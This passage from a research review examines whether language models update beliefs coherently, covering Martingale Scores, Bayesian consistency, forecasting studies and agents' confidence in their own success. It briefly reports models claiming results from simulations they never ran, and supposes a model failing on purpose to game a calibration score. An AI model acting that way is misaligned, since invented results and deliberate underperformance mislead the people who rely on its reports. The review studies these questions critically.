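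Reasoning can also raise confidence on all questions alike, which the Martingale Score does not detect. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) had models judge how confident climate scientists were in statements from United Nations climate reports. The longer Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason, the more it overestimated the scientists' confidence. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, became less overconfident with more reasoning. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 49 points with no reasoning to 25 with heavy reasoning, because its accuracy rose from 46% to 74% while its average confidence rose only slightly, from about 95% to 98%. The Llama figures do not measure revisions of a forecast about a fixed event, because when a model changes its answer, its confidence refers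 to a different claim.

### Does entrenchment make forecasts worse?

In forecasting, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. With chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than always answering 50% would earn, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a worse one. The relationship did not appear in paper review, and He et al. suggest this is because acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as ground truth.

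He and colleagues describe the link in forecasting as causal, but their experiment doesn't establish that. Because they chose the prompts, it can show how a prompt affects the Martingale Score and accuracy, but not that the change in one caused the change in the other. The prior-conforming prompt tells the model not to mention the opposite view, which could harm a forecast whether or not the belief drifts. They controlled for the prompt, model and method, which helps with differences between those categories but not with other differences between setups.

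Part of the link may also be arithmetic. These models barely beat a constant forecast of 50%, so they seem to have known little about the outcomes. If a forecaster knows nothing and half the events happen, a forecast of q has an expected Brier score of 0.25 + (q − 0.5)². Moving q away from 50% therefore makes the score worse, whether through entrenchment or an overconfident first guess. If a model did know something about the outcomes but its forecasts were too close to 50%, the same movement would improve its score.

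A more direct test is to estimate the drift on half of the questions, remove it from the final forecasts on the other half, and check whether their Brier scores improve. If they do, the predictable part of the revisions was making the forecasts less accurate. If they get worse, the reasoning was probably correcting underconfident initial forecasts.

### Testing models on their own samples

Another kind of test needs no judge and relies on the fact that text a model generates at random contains no new information about the world. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could predict the next patient's result immediately, or after inventing results for other patients. Any one set of invented results may change the prediction, but the average prediction over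 many sets should equal the original.

They tested this on models from Llama 2 to GPT-4, using artificial data. In the simplest task, a model saw 50 results, each 0 or 1 like a coin flip, and then continued the sequence. Over 25 further results, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, although GPT-4 did not in two of the three versions. Violations were more common over 100 results. In a task with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a task about symptoms and disease written in ordinary language.

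A model is also more likely to go wrong at some point in a longer sequence. If the chance is 1% at each result, it rises to 22% over 25 results and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short sequences and removed outliers. Their results are now mostly of historical interest, since the models are several generations old and predicting coin flips is very different from how people use them.

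Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told a model to write a list of 100 answers to the same question, each drawn at random according to the probability it assigned to each option. Because there were only a few options, they could calculate the model's exact probabilities at every point in the list. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. With OLMo-3-7B, they also drifted early.

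The drift almost disappeared when the researchers first asked the plain question five separate times and put those "seed" answers at the top of the list. They also fine-tuned the models so that their early probabilities matched their later ones, which reduced the drift further. But a settled belief was not necessarily a good one, as Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy shows:

| Benchmark | Asked directly | List without seeds | List with five seeds |
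|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| AI2-ARC | 80.5% | 62.6% | 80.7% |
| TinyMMLU | 61.2% | 46.0% | 61.2% |

Without seeds, the model settled on beliefs much worse than the ones it had when asked directly. Kim and colleagues suggest that the list stabilises because the model treats its earlier answers as a summary of its own uncertainty. The model may instead be copying those answers, so an early wrong answer could become a stable one. The instructions were also unusual, since they told the model to ignore its previous answers while writing all its answers in one list. Some of the early drift may reflect difficulty in producing random answers on request rather than a change of belief.

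### What coherence is worth without accuracy

A forecaster who never changes her probabilities satisfies the martingale property perfectly, whether she says 50% to everything or gives a false claim 90%. The one who always says 50% would also have had a better Brier score than the more entrenched setups in He and colleagues' forecasting test. In Kim and colleagues' tests on CommonsenseQA, adding five seeds reduced the drift in Llama-3.1-8B's beliefs but raised its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.13 to 0.20. With fine-tuning as well, the error fell to 0.07, below the 0.11 for direct questions.

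Coherence still has some practical value. If a model's beliefs drift as it reasons, the probability a user receives depends on how long the model runs, and someone who wants a more confident answer can get one by letting it run longer. Without drift, stopping earlier or later doesn't change the probability on average. Predictable drift is also a fault that operators can find before any outcomes are known, although they need outcomes to tell whether the first or the final belief was closer to the truth.

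He et al. suggest using the Martingale Score as a training objective. A model could most easily score zero by repeating its first probability after every step, even when its reasoning had uncovered a mistake, so the training would also have to reward accuracy.

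## Language models that revise on new evidence

A model that rethinks a question without new evidence should, on average, keep the belief it started with. When it reads something new, its belief should usually move, and researchers need a standard for how far it should move. Studies have used the movement of a human crowd, the model's own probabilities for the evidence, exact answers from Bayes' rule, and the martingale property. Their results differ on whether models' beliefs move too little or too much, partly because they measured the movement differently.

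### Headlines and the Metaculus crowd

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared six small models with the Metaculus community on 1,613 pairs, each with a yes-or-no question and a news item. The questions opened after October 2023 and had at least 100 forecasts each. The team used the comments under each question to find when news had probably arrived. For each comment, they searched Google for articles from the week before and kept the one that most resembled the comment. The models saw only the article's headline.

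Each model answered twice. The first prompt gave the date the question opened, and the second gave the article's date and headline. The model rated the event's likelihood from 1 to 10, which the team converted to a probability. They recorded whether the probability rose, fell or stayed the same, and checked whether the crowd's forecast had moved the same way over the same period.

The directions matched in only 22% to 35% of cases, while choosing among the three labels at random would match 33% of the time. Models trained to reason did better than similar models without that training. When the team asked directly which way the headline should move the forecast, the best model's agreement rose to 49%. Giving the two larger reasoning models every headline since the question opened lowered their agreement, and showing models the crowd's forecast didn't help.

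The rating scale explains some of the poor agreement. A model could not change its answer by less than about ten percentage points, but even the smallest movement by the crowd counted as up or down. If the crowd went from 62% to 63%, a model that sensibly kept its rating at 6 was marked wrong.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond too little to news. The larger models did favour "still" when asked directly for a direction, but in the numerical test, models often changed their forecasts when the crowd had not. The study's measures of the size of these changes can't show whether models move too little or too much. They square the difference between the model's change and the crowd's, so moving ten points too little gives the same error as moving ten points too far.

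Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the headlines. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, took questions from the June 2026 version of ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions about future events. They asked models for the probabilities of related events and checked whether the answers broke rules of probability, for example by making a film more likely to score above 95% on a review site than above 90%. When each probability came from a separate conversation, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When the probabilities came from one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. The before-and-after forecasts in the news study came from separate prompts, so they probably contain some of the same inconsistency. Asking each question a second time without the headline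 would have shown how much.

### Is the crowd a fair standard?

If a headline justifies a ten-point rise but the crowd has so far moved only four points, a model that rises ten points is six points from the crowd, while a model that ignores the headline is only four points away and gets the better score. Pooled forecasts can lag even when no individual forecaster is slow, though the delay seems to be short on Metaculus's busiest questions. Timing may be a bigger problem than this lag. The second date is the day the article came out, and if the crowd's forecast comes from that day, many forecasters would not have read the article yet.

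The crowd also had far more information than the model. Changes in the crowd's forecast since the question opened reflect the passage of time and, in some cases, months of news, whereas the model usually received one headline and a new date. Even a perfect forecaster with so little information would often revise its forecast less than the crowd did.

Then there is the way the study converts the crowd's probability, P, before comparing it with the model's:

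h = 1 / (1 + e^(−log₂ 2P))

This leaves 50% unchanged but turns 90% into 70% and 100% into 73%. If the crowd and the model both rise from 50% to 90%, the crowd's change counts as 20 points and the model's as 40, so the model seems to have moved twice as far. A fall in the crowd's forecast from 50% to 10% is barely affected, counting as 41 points instead of 40.

P is also the crowd's probability for the outcome that eventually occurred, whereas the study defines the model's belief as the probability of "yes". On a question that resolved "no", the same news should move those two numbers in opposite directions. Unless the team flipped one of them, a model that agreed with the crowd would be marked as disagreeing.

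Yuan and colleagues chose the crowd as their benchmark because scoring against outcomes would penalise justified uncertainty. A forecaster who gives 10% to an event that then happens may have been right to do so. This is a good objection to scoring a single forecast, but such accidents average out over many questions. The error regression described earlier could replace the comparison with the crowd. The 1,613 pairs include repeated questions, so there are fewer independent outcomes than pairs, but the regression would at least show the direction of the error.

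All six models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of late 2026. The study is therefore more useful for designing such a test than for judging how current models respond to news.

### Agreement with Bayes' theorem

A model's own probabilities can replace the crowd's. Suppose someone discussing novelists with a model mentions a preference for social observers. If the model assigns this remark three times the probability when the speaker admires Jane Austen as when the speaker admires Shakespeare, the remark should triple the model's odds that this person admires Austen rather than Shakespeare, whatever those odds were before.

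Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, ran 6,460 comparisons of this kind. For two possibilities, c₁ and c₂, and a piece of evidence, x, they calculated

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

All of the probabilities came from the model's token probabilities, in separate runs. For a perfect Bayesian the two updates are equal.

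The correlation between the models' updates and those required by Bayes' theorem ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters. Larger models agreed better with the theorem, with a correlation of 0.906 between agreement and the logarithm of model size. But a model that doubled every update would have the same correlation as one that got every update right, so this measure can't show whether models update by the right amount.

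The slope of observed on expected updates shows whether a model revises as far as its own probabilities imply. It was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the ten models that Imran and colleagues list, so each moved less than half as far as implied. The true slopes may be higher, because random error in the expected updates flattens the measured slope. If that error caused all of the scatter, the true slope would be the measured slope divided by the squared correlation, which gives 0.74 to 0.93 for the largest model in each family. Even on this assumption, the most favorable one, those models moved slightly too little. Imran and colleagues also found flatter slopes when the evidence was a sentence to which the model assigned a very low probability, and they suspect that the unusual sentences they used partly explain this.

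These were all base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or reason. Newer models do much better when the strength of the evidence is known. For example, *Who is More Bayesian*, a 2025 comparison of people and ChatGPT, found that GPT-4o's beliefs in a standard experiment were almost the same as a Bayesian's, while the older GPT-3.5's were much noisier.

Filbry and colleagues set a harder version of this task. They invented protein classes and laboratory tests, and gave each model every probability it needed to work out which of eight classes a protein belonged to. Without reasoning, five open models gave probabilities that drifted far from the correct ones after a few test results. By the end, they gave the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a Bayesian program that chose its own tests did. With reasoning, the three newer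 models were nearly exact, and most of their remaining mistakes were in arithmetic.

In another version, the calculation had no exact solution and required a simulation. Models set the problem up correctly but sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

Forecasting is harder than this in one important way, because a forecaster who reads a headline isn't told how likely it was to appear if the event were not going to happen. A model can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still update badly if it misjudges how strong the evidence is, as people systematically do.

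### Weak signals and strong signals

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths. In the simplest version, each person started with a belief of 50% and then saw one signal of known accuracy. A signal that is right 70% of the time, like a ball from the urn described earlier, should move that belief to 70%.

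People moved too little after signals that were more than about two-thirds accurate, and too far after those less than 60% accurate. They treated the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong as they were. Augenblick and colleagues explain this by imprecise perception, which pulls every signal towards a middling strength. If S is the log-odds that a Bayesian would reach from 50%, people act as if it were

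0.88 × S^0.76

This formula implies the following beliefs:

| Accuracy of the signal, and correct belief | Belief the formula predicts |
|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% |
| 55% | 56.5% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 70% | 68.5% |
| 90% | 83.2% |

An excess of one point after a weak signal matters because anyone who follows the news receives many weak signals and few strong ones. Earlier researchers had mostly seen underreaction because they chose strong signals. A survey of 21 papers with more than 500 experimental treatments included no signal less than 60% accurate.

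Betting and financial markets showed a similar pattern. Nobody knows how strong each piece of market news is, so Augenblick and colleagues used the time left before the outcome as a rough guide to its strength, since today's news usually reveals little about share prices three months from now and a lot about tomorrow's. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index moved too much when the outcome was far away and too little in roughly the last two weeks. If Metaculus forecasters behave the same way, they would be an unreliable standard for models, because a model that responded correctly would seem too slow beside them on distant questions and too fast on those about to resolve.

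The evidence that language models share this pattern is weaker than some citations suggest. In their study of laboratory experiments, Akke and colleagues cite *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) for the claim that language models overreact to weak signals. That paper uses sixteen questions from psychology and two tasks from economics. In one of the economics tasks, models forecast the next numbers in series with different levels of persistence, which determines how much the latest number helps predict later ones. Smaller models, such as Claude 3 Haiku, forecast as if each change would last longer than it did, while larger models were closer to the truth. On the ten psychology questions about beliefs, the largest models mostly gave rational answers. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

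*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a similar forecasting task with Qwen3-32B. It regresses forecast errors on revisions for series at six levels of persistence. The slope was negative at every level, which usually means overreaction, and the effect was strongest when changes in the series were short-lived. The latest number is least useful for predicting those series, so the result fits the theory that weak signals cause overreaction.

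Random error in the forecasts could also produce this result. If the latest number doesn't help predict the next one, a rational forecast would never change, so every revision would be random error. An error that raises the current forecast also raises the revision and lowers the outcome relative to the forecast, which gives a slope of −0.5 without any overreaction. In a series whose changes are permanent, most of each revision is a response to real news, and the slope is close to zero. An unbiased but inconsistent forecaster would therefore seem to overreact most to short-lived changes, as Qwen3-32B did.

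Two other experiments found that models misjudge the strength of evidence, but they don't agree on whether models overestimate or underestimate it. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, asked Llama-3.1-70B what cards its opponent held in poker. Its 1,084 answers were slightly closer to what the visible cards implied alone than to what the cards and the opponent's bets implied together, so it seems to have given the bets too little weight. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models judge how likely they were to convict a defendant. Under Bayes' rule the order of the evidence makes no difference, but the models' probabilities fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when the prompt told them to update like a Bayesian. The paper attributes this to the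 models sticking to the first strong signal, but the fall could equally be an overreaction to the weak evidence.

### Models choosing experiments

The most detailed evidence of overreaction comes from Akke and colleagues. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven sets of published laboratory results, covering proteins, chemical reactions, solar-cell materials, peptides and metal catalysts. One set covered 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature. In each of ten rounds, the model picked five combinations and then saw how well each had worked.

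Each task came in three versions. The default version gave the real names and properties of the chemicals. A second version kept most of the properties but replaced the names with labels such as "ligand 1". The "blind" version removed the chemistry and presented the options as things like cars, trees and animals. If models rely too heavily on prior knowledge of chemistry, they should do so less in the blind version.

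The team measured the model's beliefs in two ways. GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimated, for each option, the probability that it belonged to the best combination. The team also inferred beliefs separately from how often the model's choices included each option. The two measures correlated at 0.76 over 13,484 reasoning texts from six of the seven datasets.

After correction for measurement noise, the Martingale Score was negative and excess movement was positive in all three versions and at every step. All five models overreacted to a similar degree. Beliefs inferred from the models' choices gave the same result as beliefs read from their reasoning.

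Beliefs moved about three times as much at the first update as at later ones. Akke and colleagues interpret this as the data overwriting most of the models' prior beliefs. But a Bayesian's beliefs would also move most when the first results arrive, so a large first move isn't by itself a sign of overreaction. The corrected slope can't be used to check the first update either, because it requires an earlier reading and there isn't one.

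The models also kept choosing combinations close to those they had already tested. Their reasoning mentioned exploration 92% of the time, but explicitly telling them to explore changed nothing. They explored more when the team removed the list of past results from the prompt and let them learn from the data only through a statistical tool. Akke and colleagues call the tendency to stay close to past results "context-stickiness" and think it also causes the overreaction. Their experiment supports this explanation for the models' choices, since removing the list changed them, but the link to beliefs is an inference.

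It is also unclear what the two belief measures captured. A good experimenter may test one ligand in this round and a different one in the next simply to learn about both. Beliefs inferred from those choices would swing even if the experimenter's opinion of each ligand hardly changed. Reasoning texts are less exposed to this problem, although they also discuss what to test next, and the judge could see the final choices. The judge did not just copy those choices, since in 35% of rounds the model left out an option that the judge had rated most likely. The beliefs were also overconfident, with Brier scores of about 0.30, but the overconfidence could come from the models or from the judge.

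The models overreacted, but their prior knowledge of chemistry helped about as much as one extra round of data on average. That estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. No version of the models clearly beat the average of the standard statistical methods.

### Why reasoning entrenches and data overturns

He et al. found that when a model reasons without new evidence, its beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean. Akke et al. used a corrected version of the same statistic and found the opposite. The two studies had no models in common, and the models in the earlier study were about a year older, which may account for some of the difference.

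Measurement noise can't reconcile the two results, but it does affect how much weight each of the findings deserves:

| Study | Reported error | Effect of random error in the readings |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Entrenchment | Hides entrenchment |
| Akke and colleagues | Overreaction | Looks like overreaction, but they corrected for it |
| Imran and colleagues | Updates too small | Makes updates look too small |
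| *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* | Overreaction | Looks like overreaction |

The findings in the first two rows are therefore more secure than the others, and they are the two that seem to conflict.

Prior knowledge seems to make little difference once data are available. The models that chose experiments overreacted about as much when they knew the real chemicals as when they were choosing between cars and trees. Prior knowledge might still explain why models entrench, since He and colleagues asked about real events, opinions and papers, on which models already have many views. They didn't test a subject the models knew nothing about, so whether models would still entrench on one is unknown.

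Weak evidence is another possible cause, and the one Akke and colleagues favour. A few results from a huge set of possibilities are a weak signal, and people overreact to weak signals. Their data give this explanation only limited support. A round of tests covered 1% of the possible combinations in the smallest dataset and less than 0.01% in the largest, yet they report similar overreaction in all the datasets. Coverage is a crude measure of the strength of evidence, since one result can be informative about many similar combinations, but if strength had a large effect, it might have shown up across so wide a range.

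I find the difference in what the models were reading more convincing.

 Both tendencies turned up in a single experiment, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025).

The models answered a question, received advice of known accuracy, and could then change their answer. They favoured their earlier answer when they could see it. When it was hidden, advice against it moved their confidence 2.58 times as far as it would have moved an ideal Bayesian's, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. The same model can therefore hold on to an answer or give it up too easily, depending on whether its prompt shows that answer.

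Models may give too much weight to whatever they have just read or written. This would explain both the entrenchment in He and colleagues' experiments, where the newest text was the model's own argument, and the overreaction in the laboratory tasks, where it was a list of results. This is a conjecture, because neither study changed the text while keeping the model and the question the same.

The same process could also produce both entrenchment and overreaction. Suppose the results so far justify a belief of 60%, and the model's reasoning then raises it to 70%. Within that round, this looks like entrenchment, because the belief has moved further in the direction it already leaned. In the next round, the model reads the longer list of results and again becomes more confident than they justify. A belief that is too extreme tends to fall back as more results come in, so a researcher who recorded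 only the belief at the end of each round would see overreaction. To test this explanation, the researcher could record the belief twice per round, once when the results arrive and again after the reasoning. The first recorded belief should be about as confident as the results justify, and the second should be too confident.

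## Models' changing estimates of their own success

A model that chooses experiments or repairs software can also forecast whether it will succeed. These forecasts are easier to test than forecasts of AGI, because the task ends within minutes or hours and a grader can check the result.

In-advance confidence is the probability of success that a model states before attempting a task. It has to refer to the whole task, because multiplying the model's confidence in each step can give the wrong answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a two-step task in which one fair coin decides both steps. A confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated, but multiplying the two gives 25%, when the true chance of success is 50%.

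### Overconfidence and discrimination

Overconfidence is a model's average stated confidence minus its success rate. Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher confidence to tasks it can do than to tasks it can't. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A model that gives 95% confidence before every success and 90% before every failure has perfect discrimination, but is badly overconfident if it often fails.

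Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models in advance how confident they were that they would complete tasks that required typing commands into a computer. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one with 100 tasks and the other with 89 harder ones.

| Model | Success, easier benchmark | Overconfidence (points) | Success, harder benchmark | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
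| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

All three models lowered their confidence on the harder benchmark by almost as much as their success rate fell. Their estimates for individual tasks were less reliable. Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 88% chance of success on a task that it failed in all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2, the largest of the three, had a Brier score of 0.21 on the easier benchmark. It would have scored 0.20 or better by giving its true average success rate, 72.8%, for every task.

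Large models can be overconfident too. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks tested, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66.

### A test for drift

Suvarna and colleagues asked models for one estimate of their own success per task. If a researcher instead asks repeatedly while the model works, the answers are fixed-event forecasts, meaning successive forecasts of the same outcome. Their average over many tasks should be the same at the last step as at the first.

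Suppose a model's average confidence rises from 70% at the first step to 80% at the last, and it succeeds on 60% of the tasks. It ends up 20 points too confident. Ten of those points were there from the start, and the other ten are drift. Two other models might start at the same 70% and have the same success rate:

| Average confidence | Initial overconfidence | Drift | Final overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
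| 70%, then 80% | 10 | +10 | 20 |
| 70%, then 70% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 70%, then 60% | 10 | −10 | 0 |

The second model passes the drift test but is still overconfident. The third fails the test because its revisions were predictable, but it may have started out too optimistic, like the urn forecaster with the wrong starting probability, and then applied Bayes' rule correctly at every step. Only the first model's estimates moved away from the truth, which should not happen on average when updating is correct.

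Detecting drift takes much less data than detecting a correlation between revisions. If the changes in confidence have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average change over 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.1 points. But a model that misjudges how hard a benchmark is will revise its confidence in the same direction on nearly every task, so testing on several benchmarks gives better evidence than adding more tasks from the same one.

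### Learning from failed contracts

The most detailed study of models' confidence before they attempt a task is *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025). They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

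In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for an incorrect one. The prompt included all its earlier decisions and their results. The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model could solve and 193 that none could, and the experiment used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable contracts. Each contract therefore had a 50% chance of being solvable, regardless of what came before it.

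Since each contract was a different task, the changes in confidence are not revisions of a single forecast. But the average difficulty was the same at every position, so a change in average confidence shows what the models learned from experience.

Some models learned much more than others. GPT-4.1's average confidence hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less confident and much more selective, accepting about half of the contracts from the fifth onwards. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 made the largest gains in profit, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Every model's average confidence was still above 50% at the ninth contract.

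A model's estimate can rationally stay above 50%. Suppose a model initially expects to succeed 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if it had already succeeded on eight tasks out of ten. After four successes and four failures, Bayes' rule gives 12/18, or 67%. Eight results are too few to overturn a firm belief, but they should change it by more than GPT-4.1's confidence changed.

Accepting half of the contracts at random would have earned nothing on average, as would accepting all of them. A model profits only if it mostly declines the contracts it would fail. If it accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the others, it earns an average of 20 cents per contract. Sonnet 3.5's discrimination didn't improve, so it could already tell to some extent which contracts it would fail, but it made little use of this until it started declining more of them.

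Each model accepted nearly all contracts above some level of stated confidence and declined nearly all those below it. The models were risk-averse, which is why a small fall in confidence could lead to many more refusals. The match between confidence and decisions suggests that the stated numbers are meaningful, but the models gave both in the same reply, so they may simply have chosen the decision to fit the number.

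Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, avoided this problem by asking for confidence separately. The four models' confidence still predicted which questions they would decline to answer. In one, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also changed the internal activity associated with confidence. Raising it made the model decline less often, and lowering it had the opposite effect. However, they had identified that activity partly from how likely the model was to decline, which may account for some of the effect.

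### Confidence after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment comes closest to a drift test. The models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and could make up to 70 tool calls (commands run on a computer) per task. After every call, the researchers prompted the model to estimate its chance of solving the problem with its remaining calls. The first estimate therefore came after one call, slightly later than a true measure of in-advance confidence would.

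The experiment covered ten models, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately. All of them were overconfident.

| Model | Average confidence during the task | Discrimination after the task, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fell substantially | Significantly better |
| GPT-4.1 | No substantial fall | Significantly better |
| o1 | No substantial fall | Significantly better |
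| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | No substantial fall | Significantly better |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | No substantial fall | No significant improvement |
| Claude Sonnet models | Rose | No significant improvement |

GPT-4o was the weakest model at the task and the only one that became much less overconfident. The reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting their own success.

The Sonnet models quickly became more confident on tasks they would complete, which at first improved their discrimination. They then slowly became more confident on tasks they would fail, and their discrimination fell below its starting level. It recovered for several of the models when they had to assess their submitted work.

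Hindsight can explain why confidence rises on successful tasks, as with the urn observers, but not why it rises on failed tasks, where a flawless forecaster's confidence should fall on average. The loss of discrimination between successes and failures is also a bad sign, because a forecaster who keeps all her earlier evidence shouldn't become worse at telling them apart.

After the model submitted its work on a task, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to the 70th call, so every average covers the same tasks. If they had made the common mistake of dropping each task at submission, the later averages would have covered only the slowest and probably hardest tasks.

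The Sonnet models' revisions were predictable, since anyone who knew about the upward drift could have expected their confidence to rise. But Barkan and colleagues did not test whether one revision predicts the next, and the averages alone don't show whether the models drifted steadily or responded slowly to good news.

An average can also hide predictable revisions. Suppose a model's estimates of its chance of success start at 60% on half of its tasks and 80% on the other half, and end at 56% and 84%. The average stays at 70%, but the Martingale Score is +0.4, which is strong entrenchment. The experiment recorded up to 70 estimates for each task, so the data needed to check for this already exist.

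### Confidence that falls and then recovers

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a very different pattern on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. A second copy of the model, rather than the one doing the work, estimated the chance of success before the attempt, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code.

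| Average confidence | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Claude's average estimate fell by 47 points and then rose by 44. Comparing only the first and last estimates would show almost no drift for Claude or GPT and miss a very large predictable swing in between.

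The copies did have different information, since the final reviewer saw the finished code but no record of how the model had written it. That difference doesn't justify the swing in their average estimates, because calibrated probabilities average out to the success rate whatever information they are based on. Every average in a column should therefore match the bottom row.

Some of the swing in the estimates probably came from the prompts. Kaddour and colleagues asked the copies to consider whether there were signs of confusion during the attempt, and to review the code afterwards. When they told the reviewing copies to look for bugs instead, the average estimate fell by 12 to 15 points. The copies may also have given lower estimates during the attempt because the work was unfinished.

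As the models' confidence fell, their estimates became better calibrated on average, but the drop was little help in predicting which attempts would fail. GPT's and Claude's confidence fell by similar amounts on successes and failures. Claude's fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points).

Barkan and colleagues' results may differ from Kaddour and colleagues' partly because the two groups took readings at different stages of the work. Barkan and colleagues carried forward each model's last estimate, so most of their later averages describe finished work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' three middle readings all describe work in progress. The models, benchmarks and prompts also differed. No one seems to have run both procedures on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether models generally gain or lose confidence as they work.

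### Does control over the outcome change the standard?

A model working on a task helps to determine the outcome, unlike someone forecasting an election. It should still expect no drift, provided that its estimate allows for what it will do later. Suppose its first approach has a 40% chance of working, and if it fails there is time for a second approach that works half the time. The model's confidence should start at

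0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%

If the first approach works, the model's confidence rises to 100%, and if not, it falls to 50%, so the average is still 70%. If the model had reported only the 40% chance that its current approach would work, its estimate would rise by 30 points on average, because it had ignored its ability to recover.

Letting a model choose when to stop doesn't create drift either. A model might submit its work as soon as its confidence reaches 95%, but the tasks on which it never reaches 95% offset those increases in the average. Researchers would create drift only by leaving those tasks out.

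A model's control over its own success complicates scoring, because the model could get a perfect score by stating 0% and then failing on purpose. Barkan and colleagues' prompt told the models that the evaluation concerned the accuracy of their estimates, not success at the task, although it also asked them to try their best. The models were overconfident, which suggests that they did not use this strategy. Asking for confidence estimates may also affect how well a model does the task. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, average success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as the methods for tracking uncertainty became more elaborate. An auditor should therefore take the success rate from the same runs as the confidence estimates.

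Models may report their confidence in the current approach rather than in the whole task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step while answering difficult questions, mostly by searching the web. On one benchmark, the models changed direction in 87% of attempts, averaging 8.5 changes per attempt. Before the last change, stated confidence had almost no relationship with whether the final answer was correct, but afterwards the relationship grew steadily stronger. Averaged across models and benchmarks, confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.60 halfway through an attempt and 0.85 at the end.

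Confidence was more informative during command-line tasks, where earlier actions have lasting effects and models change direction less often. GLM-4.7's AUROC was 0.72 halfway through these tasks, compared with at most 0.62 at any intermediate point in the research tasks.

These changes of direction can explain why early confidence is poor at separating attempts that succeed from those that fail, but not why it is so high. Estimates that left out the chance of switching to a better approach would be too low. Halfway through, the models in Li and colleagues' study had an average confidence of 77% and a success rate of about 31%, so they must have greatly overestimated their chances of succeeding with their current approach or of finding a better one.

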